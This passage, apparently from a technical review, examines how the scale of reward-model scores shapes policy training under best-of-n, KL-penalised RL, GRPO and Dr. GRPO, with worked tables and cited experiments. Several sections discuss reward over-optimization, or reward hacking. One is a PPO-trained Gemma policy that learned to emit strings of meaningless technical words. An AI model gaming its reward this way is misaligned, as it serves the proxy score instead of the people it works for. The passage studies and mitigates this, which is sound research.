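where a corrects the scale and c removes the bonus for length. In the worked example, the right values add back the 2 points and divide by three, which turns −0.5 into the true gap of 0.5. The same formula works for any feature that a developer can measure, such as the number of bullet points.

The human labels determine how much of the teacher's preference for length counts as bias. People sometimes prefer a longer answer because it contains more, and a correction that forced the effect of length to zero would remove that preference too. If the human judges overrate length, the fitted correction will keep their bias. The formula also can't correct for a feature it doesn't include.

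## How policy training uses the size of the reward gap

If a reward model's gaps are all three times too large, the error may be harmless or may change the policy drastically, depending on how the developer uses the scores. Some methods use only the order of the answers, while others change the policy more when a gap is wider.

### One group of answers, three methods

In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change, and the choice doesn't depend on how far the top score is above the others.

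Reinforcement learning does change the policy. In the usual form, the policy earns the reward model's score but pays a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a constant β sets the size of the penalty. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give the formula for the policy that balances the two best:

new probability = starting probability × exp(score / β) / Z.

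Z is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Dividing one answer's probability by another's cancels Z, so training multiplies the odds between the two answers by exp(gap/β). At β = 1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a gap of 4 multiplies them by 55.

If judges split 80–20 on a pair of responses and the reward model is calibrated, training the policy at β = 1 multiplies its odds of producing the preferred response over the other by 4. A margin of 3 widens the pair's reward gap to 4.10, which raises the factor to 60.

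A third method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with others to the same prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes it and its variants as a standard part of language-model training. The policy writes a group of answers, and each one gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

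Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the starting model writes only four answers, A to D, each a quarter of the time. The table shows what the three methods do with three sets of scores.

| Scores of A, B, C, D | Best of four | Final probabilities with a penalty, β = 1 | Group-relative advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | A | 69.6%, 25.6%, 3.5%, 1.3% | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
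| 12, 9, 3, 0 | A | 95.2%, 4.7%, 0.01%, 0.0006% | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
| 4, 1, 0.5, 0 | A | 91.0%, 4.5%, 2.7%, 1.7% | 1.69, −0.24, −0.56, −0.88 |

The second set triples the rewards in the first. Best-of-four and GRPO give the same results as before, but penalised training now almost eliminates B. Raising β to 3 would restore the original probabilities. The third set keeps the order but moves B's reward close to those of C and D. No value of β would restore the first set's probabilities, and GRPO now makes B less likely instead of more likely.

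### What dividing by the spread removes

With groups of two, GRPO loses preference strength entirely. Vojnovic and Yun show that the two advantages are 1 and −1 whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 10. Large groups also lose it when a question has only two possible answers. The better answer then gets a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), however small its lead. At β = 0.04, the default in a popular training library, that is 99.8%. Ordinary penalised training at the same β would multiply the better answer's odds by only 1.28 for a gap of 0.01.

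In larger groups, dividing by the standard deviation preserves the relative gaps between rewards but can still change the result. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that include a bonus for diverse answers. With these rewards, the division shifted the predicted balance between two answers by up to 0.19, and the balance in trained nine-billion-parameter policies was within 0.01 of the prediction.

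The division also puts every prompt on the same scale. This helps if the reward model exaggerates its gaps on coding prompts but not on poems, because the exaggeration cancels. But the division also removes real differences in strength between prompts. Four answers with scores of 0.04, 0.03, 0.01 and 0 get the same advantages as the first set in the table, so they affect training just as strongly even though they barely differ. If those small differences are mostly noise, GRPO amplifies the noise. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make training unstable.

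*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that, when rewards only mark answers right or wrong, GRPO weights a small improvement in a prompt's success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division. The advantages for the first two sets of scores are then 2, 1, −1, −2 and 6, 3, −3, −6, so larger gaps again produce larger advantages. Vojnovic and Yun show that this restores the reward term of ordinary penalised training, up to a constant factor.

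Scale also matters under GRPO when a developer adds several rewards together, as *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) points out. If reward-model scores range over 12 points and a factual check adds 0 or 1, the reward-model scores will dominate the sum before GRPO normalizes it. To prevent this, the paper measures each reward's scale on the starting policy's answers and keeps that scale fixed during training.

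### The argument that order is enough

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton argue that a reward model doesn't need to learn the correct gaps between rewards. Any strictly increasing function of the true rewards ranks all answers correctly, so it also picks the same best answer. They compare this to ordinary classifiers, which people use for their accuracy even though their probabilities are often overconfident.

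On this view, the Bradley–Terry loss solves a harder problem than necessary. The alternative is to train a classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison, without seeing the other answer, and to use the classifier's log-odds as the score.

The comparison between classifiers and Bradley–Terry models covered more than 12,000 runs, using six base language models and existing reward models in place of human annotators. Each trained reward model was evaluated by how much it improved the policy's answers through best-of-500 sampling. The classifiers generally did better and lost less performance as the share of wrong labels rose, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

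These results support the argument in the case of best-of-n, where it applies most clearly. Sun, Shen and Ton limit the claim to settings such as sampling-based optimisation, and they ruled out reinforcement learning for their experiments because so many runs would have taken too much compute. Even for best-of-n, strength labels could be useful if they help a reward model rank new answers correctly.

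The argument stops applying once training has to trade one answer against another. The third set of scores in the table ranks the answers in the same order as the first but produces a different policy. Changing the scores without changing their order can also change which policy has the higher average. Suppose one policy always writes answers that score 3, while another scores 4 half the time and 1 half the time. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If a transformation turns every 4 into an 8 and leaves the other scores alone, the order of the answers is the same, but the second policy now has the higher average, 4.5 against 3. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that improves some answers can worsen others, and the sizes of the rewards determine which changes training makes.

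### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can order every pair correctly and still train a policy very slowly. This happens when it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. They measure how much these scores differ using the reward variance, which equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn at random from the policy.

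The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score.

In their main experiment, an existing reward model supplied the "true" rewards in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on its labels, using different mixes of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. They also made a compressed version of the true reward, which kept the order of all answers but put their scores closer together. They put all the models on a common scale so that differences in variance wouldn't merely reflect different units.

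| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Model trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the less accurate models even worked better than training on the true reward. The compressed reward is an increasing function of the true reward, so it meets the order-only condition perfectly. Razin and colleagues agree that such a model would be ideal for best-of-n sampling.

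After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain than either did alone, at 0.94.

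How a developer encodes preference strength could affect the variance. Soft labels near one half keep the gaps between similar answers small, and a policy's own answers to one prompt are often similar. If the loss shrinks every gap by the same factor, rescaling the scores or lowering β reverses the effect. But a loss that shrinks only the gaps between similar answers will concentrate training on prompts where the answers differ more. That is desirable when the small gaps are accurate, even though it slows progress on the other prompts. GRPO's division should largely remove the slowdown, but it also removes the emphasis on clearer differences.

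### Why larger gaps are not always better

Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models. The reward model whose scores had the highest variance for every policy also produced the largest rise in the scores it assigned. However, that model was inaccurate, and the rise did not carry over to the true reward.

Widening the reward gaps also magnifies the reward model's errors. If a reward model wrongly gives a padded answer 4 extra points, penalised training at β = 1 multiplies that answer's odds by 55. Tripling all the scores raises that factor to about 163,000. Training then pushes the policy further towards whatever the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward over-optimization or reward hacking.

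Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and then optimised policies against the smaller ones. The gold score first rose and then fell, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n. For best-of-n, it followed the formula

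gold score = d · (a − b · d),

where a and b are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The score peaks at d = a/(2b). The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 for the best of 4 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

The decline under best-of-n comes from bad answers that the reward model ranks first, which turn up more often as n grows. Badly scaled gaps can't cause it, because best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. Better information about preference strength would help only if it corrected the ranking of the top answers.

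For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved, but the gold score at any given distance stayed the same. They caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. If it holds, an error in the overall scale of the rewards would mostly change where training stops. They also expected rescaling the rewards to make little difference to their reinforcement learning runs, most of which had no penalty, because their optimiser adjusts its steps to the size of the loss.

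A policy can safely move further when its reward model has been trained on more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. With ten times as many comparisons, the divergence limit can therefore rise by about 2.3. In the simplest form of the law, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested, raises the maximum gain by only about 40%.

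They tested best-of-n and a method that reweights 8,192 sampled answers by the exponential of their scores, as in the formula for penalised training. They didn't train any policies. The square-root law fitted both methods almost equally well, with R² values of 0.992 and 0.991 for the smallest reward model, though plain log M fitted that model nearly as well. The two methods may behave similarly because they varied the strength of the reweighting and kept the best result, which cancels any error in the overall scale of the scores.

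### Bounding the reward

A developer can also reshape the scores before the policy sees them. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace each score r with

σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of an answer from the starting model. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that the new answer beats the reference answer. With a reference score of 0, the scores 4, 3, 1 and 0 become 0.98, 0.95, 0.73 and 0.50. The order stays the same, but A's lead over B shrinks from 1 to 0.03, while C's lead over D shrinks only to 0.23. The policy gains a lot by overtaking the reference answer and very little by going far beyond it.

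The policy is a two-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval against the starting model after one pass through the prompts.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Score standardised by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
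| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the lead over the reference | 70.8% |

Training on the original scores ruined the policy, which learned to write, for example, long strings of meaningless technical words. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum, which is linear at any given moment, did almost as well as the sigmoid, so the table doesn't show that the sigmoid's curve made most of the difference. Rescaling compresses the scores into a range one point wide, so the same penalty for moving away from the starting model has more effect. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues raised the penalty tenfold on the original scores, and the win rate improved. The sigmoid had a clearer advantage in a second pass, when its policy's win rate held up while that of the policy trained on rescaled scores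 fell.

In the same experiments, wide gaps were a poor guide to further improvement. The reward model's implied probability of beating the reference tracked the win rate, as judged by another language model, until that probability reached about 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39. Above that, the relationship weakened. Bounding limits the damage from larger gaps but hides any real differences among them. It also depends on calibration, because training with a margin of 3 puts even a 60% preference on the flat part of the curve.

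The sigmoid's benefit varied with the model and the algorithm. With the original scores, PPO collapsed on a 9B Gemma model and an 8B Llama model but not on Qwen3-4B. Under GRPO, the Llama policy's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the original scores and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. For Qwen3-4B, the original scores did slightly better, 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect under GRPO to its lack of a critic, the extra network that PPO trains to predict rewards and that large scores can destabilise. GRPO also divides rewards by their spread, which probably contributes by stretching the bounded rewards out again. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve the best version of the policy saved during training. It mainly makes the choice of when to stop training less critical.

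### Policies trained with and without strength information

The cleanest comparison comes from simulated control tasks. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models with plain Bradley–Terry and with their strength-ranking method, then used each to train policies for three locomotion tasks and one in which a car merges onto a highway. They trained each reward model on 4,000 comparisons and averaged the results over five runs. The strength-ranking reward models were generally more accurate and led to better policies.

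Those conditions favour using preference strength. The strengths came from differences in the true reward, so they contained no human inconsistency. A control policy also collects reward over many steps and often has to give up some now to gain more later, so the size of each reward matters more than it does in a choice between two finished answers.

The closest case for language models is work by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, who trained policies on reward models with and without margins. But their margins came from an ensemble of reward models, not from judges' grades.

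No published experiment appears to encode one set of human grades as margins, weights, soft labels and learned thresholds, and then train a language-model policy on each resulting reward model. Afsharrad and colleagues compare these encodings on reward-model benchmarks. HelpSteer2-Preference compares three losses on a benchmark and in direct preference optimization, which trains the policy without a separate reward model. The win rates that Chittepu and colleagues report also come from policies trained without one. A fair experiment would have to tune β separately for each reward model. Otherwise the loss that produced the widest reward gaps would move its policy furthest from the starting model, and the result would mostly reflect that distance.
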